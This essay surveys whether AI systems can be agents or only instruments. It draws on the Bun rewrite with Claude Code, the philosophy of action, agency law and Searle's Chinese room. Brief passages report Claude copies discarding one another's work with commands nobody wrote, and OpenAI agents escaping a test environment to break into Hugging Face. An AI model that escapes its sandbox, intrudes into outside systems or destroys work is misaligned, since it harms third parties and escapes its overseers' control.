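# Can AI systems be agents, or are they only instruments?

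## The question and its terms

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to or through. An instrument is something an agent uses to achieve the agent's own ends. People are the usual example of agents, and hammers of instruments. Since late 2024, software companies have been selling programs called "AI agents" that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Philosophers disagree about whether these programs act or whether only the people who build and use them do.

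A software project from May 2026 shows what the disagreement is about. The programmer Jarred Sumner wanted to move Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun ran to 535,496 lines, and Sumner reckoned that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He used Claude Code instead, a coding product of the AI company Anthropic, with about 64 copies of a language model running side by side at the peak. Eleven days after starting he merged a change of just over a million lines. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the work in two ways. One sentence begins "I rewrote Bun in Rust using about 50 dynamic workflows", and a later one has it that "at peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code per minute". (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral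 witness.)

Outside accounts also differ on whether they describe the agents or Sumner as doing the work. According to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter article from The Pragmatic Engineer, the parallel agents "went to work" and completed the first full translation in two days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the rewrite "his," meaning Sumner's, and jokes about how long Sumner took to finish it.

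These writers agree on the facts but disagree about whether Sumner and the software are more like an architect and her builders or a man and his washing machine. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on three files, watched the output for most of the eleven days, changed the process when it went wrong and pressed the merge button. The software produced code, checked it and corrected it. These descriptions would be true of the architect and her builders, and would pass in ordinary talk about the man and his washing machine, although nobody supposes that the machine acts as he does.

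### Three senses of "agent"

Some of the trouble comes from the word, which engineers, philosophers and lawyers use differently.

The engineering sense goes back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. Its 1995 edition, quoted in a footnote in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines an agent as anything we can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors, such as motors, to act on them. Formally, such an agent implements a function that maps everything it has sensed so far, in order, to an action. A thermostat qualifies, with one sensor and one switch. More recent definitions are narrower. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reserve the term for software that can make "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which excludes thermostats.

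The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes an agent as "a being with the capacity to act". Whether AI systems are agents therefore depends on what counts as acting. In a very loose sense, anything that brings about a change acts, as when a volcano destroys a village or detergent cleans a stain. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and sceptics about AI agency suspect that "Claude wrote the code" is true only in the loose sense.

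In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind that principal, as when an employee signs a contract for her firm. The information-systems researcher Pär Ågerfalk came close to this sense when he described digital agency as the capability of machines to act autonomously "but on behalf of humans, organisations and institutions". Hong Yu Wong replies in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that this definition leaves the philosophical question open, because even if a machine's agency is parasitic on ours, we still have to explain what the machine's acting consists in. The example of the employee supports him, since she is still acting when she serves her firm's ends.

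So a company can sell an "AI agent" in the first sense, a program that books hotels for its customers much as a legal agent would, without showing whether the program acts.

### How an AI agent is built

A present-day AI agent is built around a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. By itself the model only turns text into text, so an ordinary program around it supplies the tools. The program gives the model a list of available operations, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. When the model's output names one of these and fills in the details, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This growing text serves as the system's short-term memory. Files that the system writes and reads back later serve as longer-term memory; Sumner's copies shared a guide to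 translating Zig into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in the computer's memory. The program repeats the cycle until the output signals that the task is finished, a person steps in or it reaches some limit. Willison defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that Anthropic also quotes.

Mitchell and colleagues rank such systems by how much the model's output controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program only displays the output. At the next level, the output selects between two branches that a programmer wrote, and above that it selects a tool and the tool's inputs. In what they call a multi-step agent, the output also determines what to do next and whether to continue. Systems at the highest level write and run new code beyond any limits set in advance. Coding agents are near the top of this scale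 but don't fit it neatly, because their whole job is to write and run code, yet people still restrict what they can do. Sumner, for instance, banned several commands after the first attempt went wrong.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works unaided, from when it starts on a request until it finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shrank somewhat. These figures cover one company's product and reflect how long users let it run in practice, which may be much less than it could. The evaluation organisation METR reported a much larger figure for one of Anthropic's models, nearly five hours, but that is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sumner's eleven days differ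 from both measures because they consisted of a great many runs chained together, with a supervisor watching.

All of this concerns operational autonomy, which means working without step-by-step human control. Philosophers often use "autonomy" in the stronger sense of self-government, which means setting or endorsing the ends one pursues. A system could operate on its own for a year without doing either.

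### Acting and being moved

Wong uses two cases to show what acting is. In the first, a person raises her hand to greet a friend. In the second, her hand goes up because a researcher applies a magnetic pulse to her brain. The movement might look the same to an onlooker, but she does something only in the first case; in the second, something happens to her. The same contrast holds between kicking a ball and the jerk of a knee under a doctor's hammer. It also holds in the mind, between reasoning one's way to a solution and having it pop into one's head while daydreaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace this idea to Aristotle, who described behaviour as self-movement, or movement with its source in the agent.

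There seem to be parallel cases in software. Two minutes into the first full run of the Bun project, copies of the model that shared a working folder began issuing commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved changes. The disk could also have filled up and ended the run. We are inclined to say that the system did the first, whereas the second would have happened to it. Wong considers a similar contrast, between an output that comes from a learning process and one that comes from a faulty circuit. He accepts that we can draw this contrast but denies that it shows the first output to be active in any substantial way. He seems right, since a washing machine's spin cycle differs from its breaking down in much the same way.

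Wong separates two questions. The problem of action is to determine which parts of a system's behaviour are exercises of its agency and which merely happen to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the first, because they took healthy adult humans as their examples and nobody seriously doubts that those can act. We can't assume the same of infants, insects and machines. If a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is action and there is nothing to sort, so for machines the question of agenthood comes first. Wong concedes that this order is not quite strict, because judging whether something can act requires at least a rough idea of which parts of its behaviour would be its actions if it could.

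Wong sees two ways to decide whether a system is an agent. One is to compare its internal organisation with that of accepted agents, which risks ruling out designs just because they are unfamiliar. The other is to go by behaviour, which risks finding agents where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people saw agency even in geometric shapes moving about a screen. Wong concludes that an answer needs both kinds of evidence.

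### Kinds of agency, and what does not follow from them

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie observes that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. Many writers therefore distinguish several kinds of agency. Minimal agency is goal-directed, adaptive interaction with an environment. It does not require beliefs or reasons, and bacteria are the usual example. Intentional agency, the subject of most philosophy of action, is acting because of what one believes, wants and intends. Moral agency is the capacity to be held morally responsible for what one does. A cat stalking a bird plausibly has intentional agency but not moral agency.

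The cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde also use the term "minimal agency", but they add the requirement that an agent sustain itself through its own metabolism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, artificial systems lack even minimal agency on this definition. Two people can therefore agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is a minimal agent.

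Calling a program an agent does not by itself imply that it is conscious, has moral status or can be blamed. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and it has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Nearly everyone thinks a newborn baby has both, but it is not a moral agent. Some philosophers hold that some kinds of agency require consciousness, but they have to argue for that claim. At a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, the computer scientist Tegan Maharaj took the view that the forms of agency that matter for governance and safety do not require consciousness, according to Facal's (2026) summary in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

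### Today's systems and possible ones

The claim that no current system is an agent differs from the claim that no computational system could be one, and evidence for the first may not support the second. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made the first kind of claim in Montreal, arguing that contemporary language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. This leaves open whether a differently built machine could be an agent. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI, came nearer to the second claim. On her account, as Facal reports it, natural beings have a source of purpose within themselves, while artefacts get theirs from outside. She applied this to contemporary systems, but if they are not agents because they are artefacts, better engineering will not make them agents.

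Claims about current systems can also go out of date. Wong cited ChatGPT's weak results on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as one reason researchers hesitated to credit it with agency or intelligence. Later models have done much better on the original version of the test. This does not make them agents, but it means that weak ARC results are no longer a reason to doubt that they are.

Several of the other reasons on offer concern the ways in which AI systems depend on people:

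- Content dependence: a system's states mean something only because people interpret or design them so, a condition that philosophers also call derived intentionality.
- Goal dependence: others gave the system its ends, through instruction, design or training.
- Maintenance dependence: the system would stop working or existing if others did not power, repair or house it.

The Bun project arguably involved all three. The symbols the model produced were Rust code by programmers' convention, the goal was Sumner's, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. But the three don't always occur together. A guide dog gets its task from a trainer and its food from its owner, but what it sees on the pavement doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

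Both answers to the main question have defenders. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI is an advanced tool and should stay under human control. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention and monitors and reflects on itself, and machines are "currently not capable" of that. Van Biezen (2025), in *AI is not a Tool*, concludes that AI can no longer be assumed to be a "dumb tool", because people increasingly delegate to machines decisions they once made themselves.

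The titles contradict each other more than the positions do. Van Biezen uses "agency" to mean the capacity to make decisions autonomously or semi-autonomously, which a system could have without the self-reflection that Margaryan requires. Margaryan also denies agency only to present AI systems. The two differ more sharply over whether a tool can also be an agent. Margaryan contrasts "tool" with "agent", while van Biezen describes AI as "not merely" a tool, which allows for something to be both.

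## What an instrument is, and whether an agent can be one

Margaryan and van Biezen differ over whether a tool can also be an agent, and the simplest argument against AI agency depends on the answer:

1. People use AI systems as means to their own ends.
2. Whatever people use as a means to their ends is an instrument.
3. Instruments are not agents.
4. So AI systems are not agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise fits our example, since Sumner used Claude Code to port Bun to Rust, and the second is close to a definition. The third still needs examining, although it looks obvious as long as we think of instruments like hammers.

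### Instruments that act

Aristotle would have rejected the third premise. In the first book of the *Politics* he divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. A helmsman's rudder is a lifeless instrument and his lookout is a living one, because an assistant in any craft counts as an instrument of it. Aristotle is leading up to a defence of slavery, but the point about the lookout doesn't depend on it. The lookout watches the water, recognises a rock and shouts. If he sees the rock and keeps quiet out of spite, he has acted against the helmsman, which a jammed rudder does not do.

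Employees are often in the lookout's position. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The boss is using the assistant to get the document delivered, and the assistant chooses the carrier.

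Guide dogs suggest that humans aren't the only agents that can also be instruments. A blind person uses the dog to get around, but trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command that would take their owner into traffic. A dog that refuses is responding to what it sees rather than obeying its user.

Criminal law also has cases in which a person used as an instrument is still an agent. Suppose a man sends a six-year-old into a shop to steal a watch. English and American law treat the man as if he had taken the watch himself, and lawyers call the child an "innocent agent". The child is too young to be guilty of a crime, but she still waits for the shopkeeper to turn round before she puts the watch in her pocket. The same doctrine covers a nurse who gives a patient poison because a murderer has told her it is medicine. The nurse can be held responsible for most of what she does, so being someone's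 instrument on one occasion doesn't rule out moral agency either.

A defender of the argument may say that none of these is a *mere* instrument. That is true, but if a mere instrument is one that does not itself act, the defender has to show that AI systems are mere instruments, which is the point in dispute.

### A role and a kind of thing

The word "instrument" can name a role or a kind of thing. A stone has the role while somebody cracks nuts with it, and loses the role when she throws it away. A nutcracker still in its box has never had the role, but it belongs to the kind, because somebody made it to crack nuts. The lookout and the nurse have the role without belonging to the kind.

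If "instrument" names the role, the second premise is true and the third is false. If it names the kind, the third premise may be true but the second is false, since using a thing does not change what kind of thing it is. The instrumentalist could start instead from the fact that people build AI systems for use, but she would then have to show that nothing built for use can act. Sheepdogs are a problem for that claim, because they act even though breeders shaped them over many generations for herding. She might answer that the breeders started with an animal that already acted, whereas engineers start with silicon. That argument is about a system's origins, and in particular about whether goals set by its designers can be its own.

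Martin Heidegger's account of tools also makes it hard to infer that something isn't an agent from the fact that it is used. The philosopher David Holtgrave applies that account to AI in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025). A hammer is a tool because it is for driving nails, which are for joining boards, which are for making walls. Its shape and weight don't make it a tool, and if 3-D printing did away with nails, it would no longer be one in that setting. Holtgrave thinks AI systems are tools in the same sense, since doctors use them for diagnosis, which is for choosing a treatment. He grants that much more goes on inside an AI system than inside a hammer but denies that this bears on whether it is a tool. He seems right, but then learning that something is a tool tells us little about its inner workings, and those may be what make something an agent. Holtgrave allows that, on this account, a labourer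 on a building site may be both a tool and an agent.

### Köhler's working animals

Köhler (2020) holds in *Instrumental Robots* that current AI systems are agents and that we use them as instruments. He asks who is responsible when, say, a self-driving car injures someone. If the car acts on its own but cannot be held responsible, it can seem that nobody is responsible.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed that a self-driving car and its human supervisor act together. He compared them to a child and an adult robbing a bank, where the child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery but the adult is in charge and bears the responsibility. Köhler replies that acting together takes more than supervision. On Michael Bratman's theory, which Köhler thinks gives Nyholm's proposal its best chance, two people go for a walk together only if each intends that *they* walk, each intends that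 their plans fit together, and both know this about each other. But a passenger in a self-driving car need only intend to use the car to get home, and the car need only intend to reach the address.

Köhler's own model is the working animal. People use horses for travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to control pests. Under existing norms, someone who sells an attack dog must have trained it properly and must warn the buyer of the risks, and the handler must keep it away from bystanders. Köhler thinks these norms depend on control and risk, not on the animal's agency. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each have a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander, using one is as bad as using the other. He likewise reads the bank robbery as a case of an adult using a child.

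Köhler grants that AI systems are agents more than he argues for it. He adopts Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions, on which an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how it requires its surroundings to be, and a capacity to intervene when its surroundings don't match those requirements. Köhler thinks that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, probably meets these conditions, since it keeps track of the board, aims at winning and picks its moves accordingly. This assumes functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or an intention because of its role in the system, whatever the system is made of. Köhler calls agents that can't be held responsible, such as children and dogs, "minimal agents". He credits them with intentions, so in our terms they have intentional agency and not just minimal agency.

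A critic of functionalism who denies that AlphaGo Zero intends anything needs an argument from the philosophy of mind, because Köhler's animal examples show that being used does not by itself settle whether something is an agent. The examples also weaken one motive for insisting that AI systems are only tools, the fear that companies would otherwise blame their robots. The owner of an attack dog is still responsible when it bites someone, even if the dog is an agent.

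### Does an artefact's behaviour belong to it?

A stronger kind of instrumentalism starts from where an artefact's behaviour comes from. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that when a computer system behaves, the intentionality of its designer, of the system and of its user are all at work together. She later developed the idea with Mario Verdicchio, using the Volkswagen emissions fraud. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and only then reduced its emissions fully. On this view it would be a mistake to credit the software alone with the deception, because an artefact's behaviour always belongs to a whole made up of designer, artefact and user. (Johnson does not refuse the word "agent" altogether: Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, apply it to computers with a qualifier.)

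This is plainly right about Volkswagen, where no explanation of the fraud could leave out the engineers. It is harder to see why a part of the whole can't act just because others contributed. The lookout's shout depends on the captain who posted him and on the sailors who taught him what a reef looks like, but he is still the one who shouts. Johnson does have a reason for treating artefacts differently, which is that computers lack mental states, or at least intentions to act. But that reason would count against a computer's agency even if nobody had designed or used the computer, so it doesn't depend on the point about wholes.

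The Volkswagen case is also easy, since the engineers wrote the rule that produced the cheating. On the Bun project, however, copies of Claude discarded one another's work using commands that no person had written. Anthropic had trained the model, and Sumner had instructed it to do something else. Johnson and Verdicchio could still say that the behaviour belonged to the people and software as a whole, and perhaps that whole is itself an agent, but it is less clear here that the software was only an instrument.

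### The robot-painter

Holtgrave's main argument is about explanation. He assumes for the sake of argument that some coherent notion of agency fits AI systems, and asks why we should apply it when a human agent is already involved.

Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. A single line comes out as intended, but a whole picture often goes badly wrong. So the painter learns to break the work into finer commands and learns what to expect from each, until the robot is as familiar as a brush. A bystander will insist that the robot made the picture. The painter will regard the robot's strokes as the painter's own, and any fault in the picture as a mistake in using the robot. Holtgrave thinks that a bystander who gained the painter's practical knowledge would have to agree. He thinks we credit the robot with agency only because we don't know how to use it, like someone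 who tries to dry his hair with a toaster and blames the toaster for the burns.

The knowledge he has in mind can be incomplete. A photographer can master a camera without knowing the physics behind it. It also doesn't matter that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input, because an artist can use chance in a work, as the Dadaists did, and still be its only author.

Mike Masnick makes a similar argument in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. He objects to saying that such systems have gone rogue, because they were doing "literally what they were asked to do", which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. On Holtgrave's account, OpenAI had presumably not yet learned to use its tool.

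But the same reasoning can be applied to people. A theatre director who has worked with an actor for twenty years may know exactly which remark will produce which performance. A con man may know his victim so well that he never misjudges which story will make her hand over her savings. The actor and the victim both still act. Most of what the con man knows is what his victim believes, wants and fears, so his knowledge of how to direct her is largely knowledge of her as an agent. She is still an agent, so full practical knowledge of how to direct something can't be what removes its agency.

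Holtgrave offers a reply of sorts when he discusses the labourer. He thinks that if the building falls down, we can't plausibly explain the failure by the employer's ignorance of how to use labourers. But sometimes we can, as when a foreman gives a bricklayer the wrong drawings. The foreman has used him badly, but the bricklayer still laid the bricks.

Holtgrave also limits his claim to cases where the second candidate is an agent only in some weaker sense than the human, so he can still count the actor and the victim as agents. But his argument then depends on the machine's supposed agency being weaker than the human's, and he mostly takes that for granted, calling it "blatantly wild" to credit current AI with the human kind. He may be right, but the robot-painter example doesn't show that he is.

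His argument is better as a warning against treating unexpected behaviour as evidence of agency. When a machine does something we didn't intend, it may be broken or we may be misusing it, and describing it as wanting something (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") may be a way of coping with our ignorance. Similarly, a user's mastery of a system is poor evidence that the system lacks agency.

### What the law counts as an agent

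The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents. This seems to give the instrumentalists some legal support, since judges often follow Restatements, though they are not bound by them. But the classification applies to programs "at present", which, as Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, leaves room for the classification to change.

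Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted it, writes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program can't be an agent because it is not a person who can hold legal rights and owe obligations. She compares programs to typewriters and fax machines. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty equipment. An employer, by contrast, can sometimes escape liability for a wrong that an employee commits on a "frolic" of her own.

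DeMott's reason concerns legal standing and has very little to do with the capacity to act. A corporation can be a legal agent, and so can a minor, even for a contract that would not bind the minor personally. A dog cannot be one, and the Restatement's notes cite a Massachusetts case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery. Powell reports that the notes also quote the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that animals really do have purposes and desires, and that "stalking a bird" is more than an observer's description of what a cat does. So the drafters classed animals as instrumentalities while accepting that animals pursue their own ends.

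The legal scholar Joseph Sommer argued that a programmed machine has no volition because it only follows its programming. Powell answers that this applies to automated systems in predictable settings, but that systems able to handle events nobody anticipated deserve legal personality.

No court appears to have departed from the Restatement's position in 2025 or 2026. The most discussed ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon told the company to keep its AI products off the site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had to decide who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant is in use, a question that was new to it, according to Ropes & Gray's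 *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

The court answered that it was the user, with the assistant's help, and lifted the injunction. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended largely on the engineering. The user's own browser communicated with Amazon, while the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received directions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). The same is true of the boss's assistant, so this doesn't show that the software fails to act. The ruling interprets one word in one statute, and it may not be final, because Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, as FindLaw (2026) reported.

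Other cases that mention agents are about companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, could be liable as an agent. The summary in Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* shows that the alleged agent is the firm, not its program. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argued in October 2026 that "AI agent" is a technological label with no legal force in Britain, Australia or the United States.

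Daniel Gervais and John Nay have proposed separating an AI system's legal status from the question of whose conduct its actions count as. In their view, summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, AI systems already work as agents "in the practical sense", and courts can attribute what the systems do to people or companies without making the systems legal persons. On this view, a lawyer can deny that a program is a legal agent and still believe that it acts.

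### Tool AI and agent AI

Engineers draw their own distinction between a "tool AI", which only gives advice, and an "agent AI", which carries out actions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool, since it works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Desai and Riedl make a similar distinction when they say that earlier systems could write an itinerary for a week with the children, whereas an AI agent would book the day camps and the zoo trips. The difference matters for safety because a person can reject a tool's bad plan before anything happens.

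Like the ranking by Mitchell and colleagues, this contrast depends on what the surrounding program does with the output, so the same language model can fall on either side. That may matter for minimal agency, which requires interaction with an environment. But giving advice can also be an action. A lawyer who recommends a settlement has done something even if her client ignores her. And a washing machine does much more than give advice, but it isn't an agent in the philosopher's sense. An agent AI can still be an instrument, as Sumner's use of Claude Code shows.

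## Whether agency requires beliefs, desires and reasons

Deborah Johnson's claim that computers lack mental states challenges AI agency more directly than the fact that people use computers. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, a movement is an action only if it comes from the mover's own beliefs and desires. On that account, if computers have no beliefs or desires, they never act.

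### What makes a movement an action

Suppose a woman comes home after dark and flips a light switch, unaware that there is a burglar in the house. With one movement she has flipped the switch, turned on the light and alerted the burglar. Donald Davidson, who used a version of this example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), held that these are three descriptions of one event, and that the event is an action because it was intentional under at least one of them. She meant to turn on the light. She didn't mean to alert the burglar, but alerting him is still something she did.

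Davidson held that turning on the light was intentional because of what caused it. The woman wanted the room lit and believed that flipping the switch would light it. He called such a pair of desire and belief a "primary reason". It shows what she saw in favour of flipping the switch, and it also causes her to flip it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry explains why he thought a reason must do both. Larry goes to the barber, where he could get a haircut or a bottle of cream soda, and he would like either. Each desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson thought only causation could explain why the haircut, and not the soda, was his actual reason.

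In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that requests a reason. Suppose a woman turns on a light to find her keys and unknowingly alerts a burglar. If we ask why she is turning on the light, she can say that she wants to find her keys. If we ask why she is alerting the burglar, she will say she didn't know she was, and the question doesn't apply. Anscombe concluded that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Davidson thought this too strong. A man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper may be making ten copies intentionally while doubting that the tenth is legible. Davidson required only that the man know what he is doing under some description, such as writing on the page.

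Later philosophers added intentions to beliefs and desires. As Michael Bratman pointed out, someone may want clean teeth and believe that the dentist would clean them, but still not go until they intend to. The resulting view, the standard theory of action, holds that an action is what the right mental states cause in the right way.

The phrase "in the right way" is needed because of another of Davidson's examples. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slackens. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers have proposed many ways to repair the theory, but none is generally accepted.

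### The argument against machine agency

The standard theory gives the sceptic a short argument:

1. Anything that acts does something that is intentional under some description.
2. To do something intentionally is to do it because of beliefs, desires and reasons of one's own.
3. Computational systems have no beliefs, desires or reasons of their own.
4. So computational systems do not act.

A sceptic can say that when a copy of Claude discarded another copy's work on the Bun project, it neither wanted nor believed anything, so the event was not intentional under any description. On this view, the command ran and the files changed much as the climber's hand slackened.

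The argument is valid, and people have attacked it at every step.

### Spiders and single cells

Harry Frankfurt thought an account of action shouldn't start with intentional action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he compares a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs might move in the same pattern both times, but only the first spider is walking. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as between raising an arm and having it go up. Since he thought the concepts we use for deliberate human action don't apply to spiders, he concluded that those concepts can't explain the contrast.

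Frankfurt himself distinguishes action by what happens during a movement, not by what came before it. He holds that a purposive movement is action when the creature itself guides it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is still guiding the car because she would step in if it began to drift. The widening of our pupils in the dark has a purpose, but it isn't action because a mechanism in the eye guides it rather than the person.

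Defenders of the standard theory have replied that beliefs and intentions can guide action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The unnerved climber would have let go even if he had just noticed a safety latch holding the rope to his hips, so his intention was not controlling his hand. This seems a good answer for climbers, but it doesn't apply to spiders unless they have intentions.

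Something like the spider's strings is possible in software. A programmer could write a delete command into the place in the record where the model's output belongs, and the surrounding program would carry it out just as if the model had produced it. We would say the model did not issue that command. But being able to draw this contrast doesn't show that something is an agent, any more than it did for the washing machine. We can draw it for a clockwork spider too, which can walk by its spring or move because a boy pulls its legs. Frankfurt needs to explain what makes the guidance a real spider's own, but he says little about it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes several later attempts to build on his idea and recommends returning to Anscombe.

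Tyler Burge tried to fill this gap in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009). He counts a whole organism's coordinated behaviour as primitive agency when it comes from the organism's "central behavioral capacities" and not just from one of its parts. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, acts in this sense without perceiving or believing anything. Digestion, though useful, doesn't count because it isn't behaviour of the whole animal.

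It isn't obvious what "central" means in a creature without a nervous system. Fermín Fulda, who works on bacteria, describes the dilemma this seems to create. If agency presupposes cognition, bacteria must be either mere automata or thinkers. He finds neither believable, because bacteria adapt too well to be automata and cannot respond to reasons as thinkers would. He avoids the dilemma by defining agency as a capacity to respond to what the surroundings offer, which doesn't require cognition.

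If Frankfurt and Burge are right, the claim that all action is intentional under some description is false, and the argument fails as it stands. This only slightly helps the defender of AI agency. Burge's account is about organisms, so a program would have to qualify under a wider version of it. The sceptic can also still argue for the narrower conclusion that AI systems never act *intentionally*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the standard theory this way, as an account of intentional agency that leaves room for simpler kinds. The narrower conclusion still matters, because people who say that Claude wrote the code usually attribute more to it than the simple agency of a paramecium.

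### Does acting for a reason take deliberation?

Whether a machine could act for reasons of its own depends on how strictly we define that phrase. Spiegel (2024) writes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers maintain an agent must have deliberated at some point about what it intends. On that view, AI systems won't be agents until they can weigh goals they have set themselves.

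Deliberation is too strong a requirement for intentional action in general. A driver who brakes for a child does so intentionally, and for an excellent reason, without deliberating. She may have deliberated long ago, when she resolved to drive carefully, but a toddler who grabs a biscuit has no such history. The requirement also leads to a regress, because deliberating intentionally would itself require earlier deliberation, so we could never begin.

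Defenders of the standard theory mostly require less. Like Köhler, they ask only for states that play the right role, with some representing how things are and others setting a goal. The contents of these states must be able to combine, though they need not pass through conscious thought. A simple drive can make an animal eat when its blood sugar falls, but a desire for food can combine with a belief that the food is in the left-hand box today to make the animal turn left. Anscombe and Davidson both stressed this capacity to use states together as premises.

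Coding agents seem to have something like beliefs and desires. If a test fails because a library is missing, the system installs the library, and if it fails because two types don't match, the system edits the code. The goal in both cases is to pass the test, but the action depends on what the system has registered about the cause of the failure. A drive alone wouldn't explain this, though it remains open whether the system's internal states are really *about* libraries and types.

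Davidson himself required more than the right role. He argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs, because believing something requires grasping that a belief can be false, which he thought we learn only by interpreting one another's speech. This requirement excluded dogs and, at the time, every machine. Language models can now talk at length about false belief, so sceptics who rely on Davidson must explain why this talk is not the competence he had in mind. Wong regards the old insistence on language as chauvinism about human agency.

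### Searle and borrowed meaning

John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and pushes out other shapes. The people outside take his slips for sensible answers from a native speaker, but he has no idea what any of the writing means. According to Searle, a computer running a program likewise handles symbols only by their shape.

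The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the entire system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Critics say this shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because the system he carries out in his head might understand it even if he doesn't.

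Searle thought that a computer's symbols mean something in the way that a shopping list does. The word "milk" on the list is about milk because the shopper uses it to mean milk, so its meaning is derived. Her thirst, by contrast, is a thirst for something whether or not anyone interprets it that way. If all of a computer's states have only derived meaning, it has no beliefs of its own, and so nothing in it could be its reason for acting.

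Searle accepted that a machine could think. He regarded brains as machines of a sort, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain might have real beliefs. His argument is that running a program is not enough by itself to give a system beliefs. Unlike Hattiangadi's objection to contemporary language models, it applies equally to any better program.

### The two-bitser

Daniel Dennett accepted that the meaning of an artefact's states depends on us but denied that this makes artefacts different from us. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) he describes a coin detector in an American drinks machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after an old name for the quarter. When a quarter goes in, the detector enters a state, Q, and the machine releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the detector into Q, but this is an error.

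Now somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin is physically just like the American quarter. Its new owners chose it to detect quarter-balboas, so Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and the detector makes a mistake if it goes into Q when a tourist drops in an American quarter. The detector's insides are the same in both countries, so we cannot tell from them which coin Q is about.

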